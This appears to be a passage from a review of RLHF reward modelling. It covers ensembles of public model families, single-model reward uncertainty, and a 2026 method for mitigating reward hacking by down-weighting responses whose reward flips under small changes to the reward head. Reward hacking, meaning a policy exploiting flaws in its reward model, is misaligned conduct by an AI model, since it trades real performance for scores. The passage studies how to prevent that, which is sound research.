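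Public models also differ in quality and in the spread of their scores. A model whose scores vary twice as much has twice the influence on a plain mean, so developers need to rescale them. Families such as Llama and Gemma have different values from pretraining, and averaging the two gives a compromise that perhaps nobody chose. Ensemble members that don't share the policy's lineage may also be less useful in reinforcement learning. No one seems to have directly compared a pretraining ensemble with an ensemble of public families on the same comparisons, which would show whether the extra pretraining is worthwhile.

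Many recent methods estimate uncertainty with a single reward model instead of an ensemble. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) says ensembles require too much computation for reinforcement learning, and gives less weight to responses whose rewards are uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes reward models that output a probability distribution over possible rewards.

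Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask how much the reward head would have to change to move a response's reward from one side of the average to the other. If a small change is enough, they give the response less influence on the policy. In most settings with Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, this method beat the alternatives, which included an ensemble with a penalty for disagreement. But it varies only the reward head, not the hidden representation, so if pretraining has led the model to represent a bad response much like good ones, small changes to the head won't reveal the mistake.
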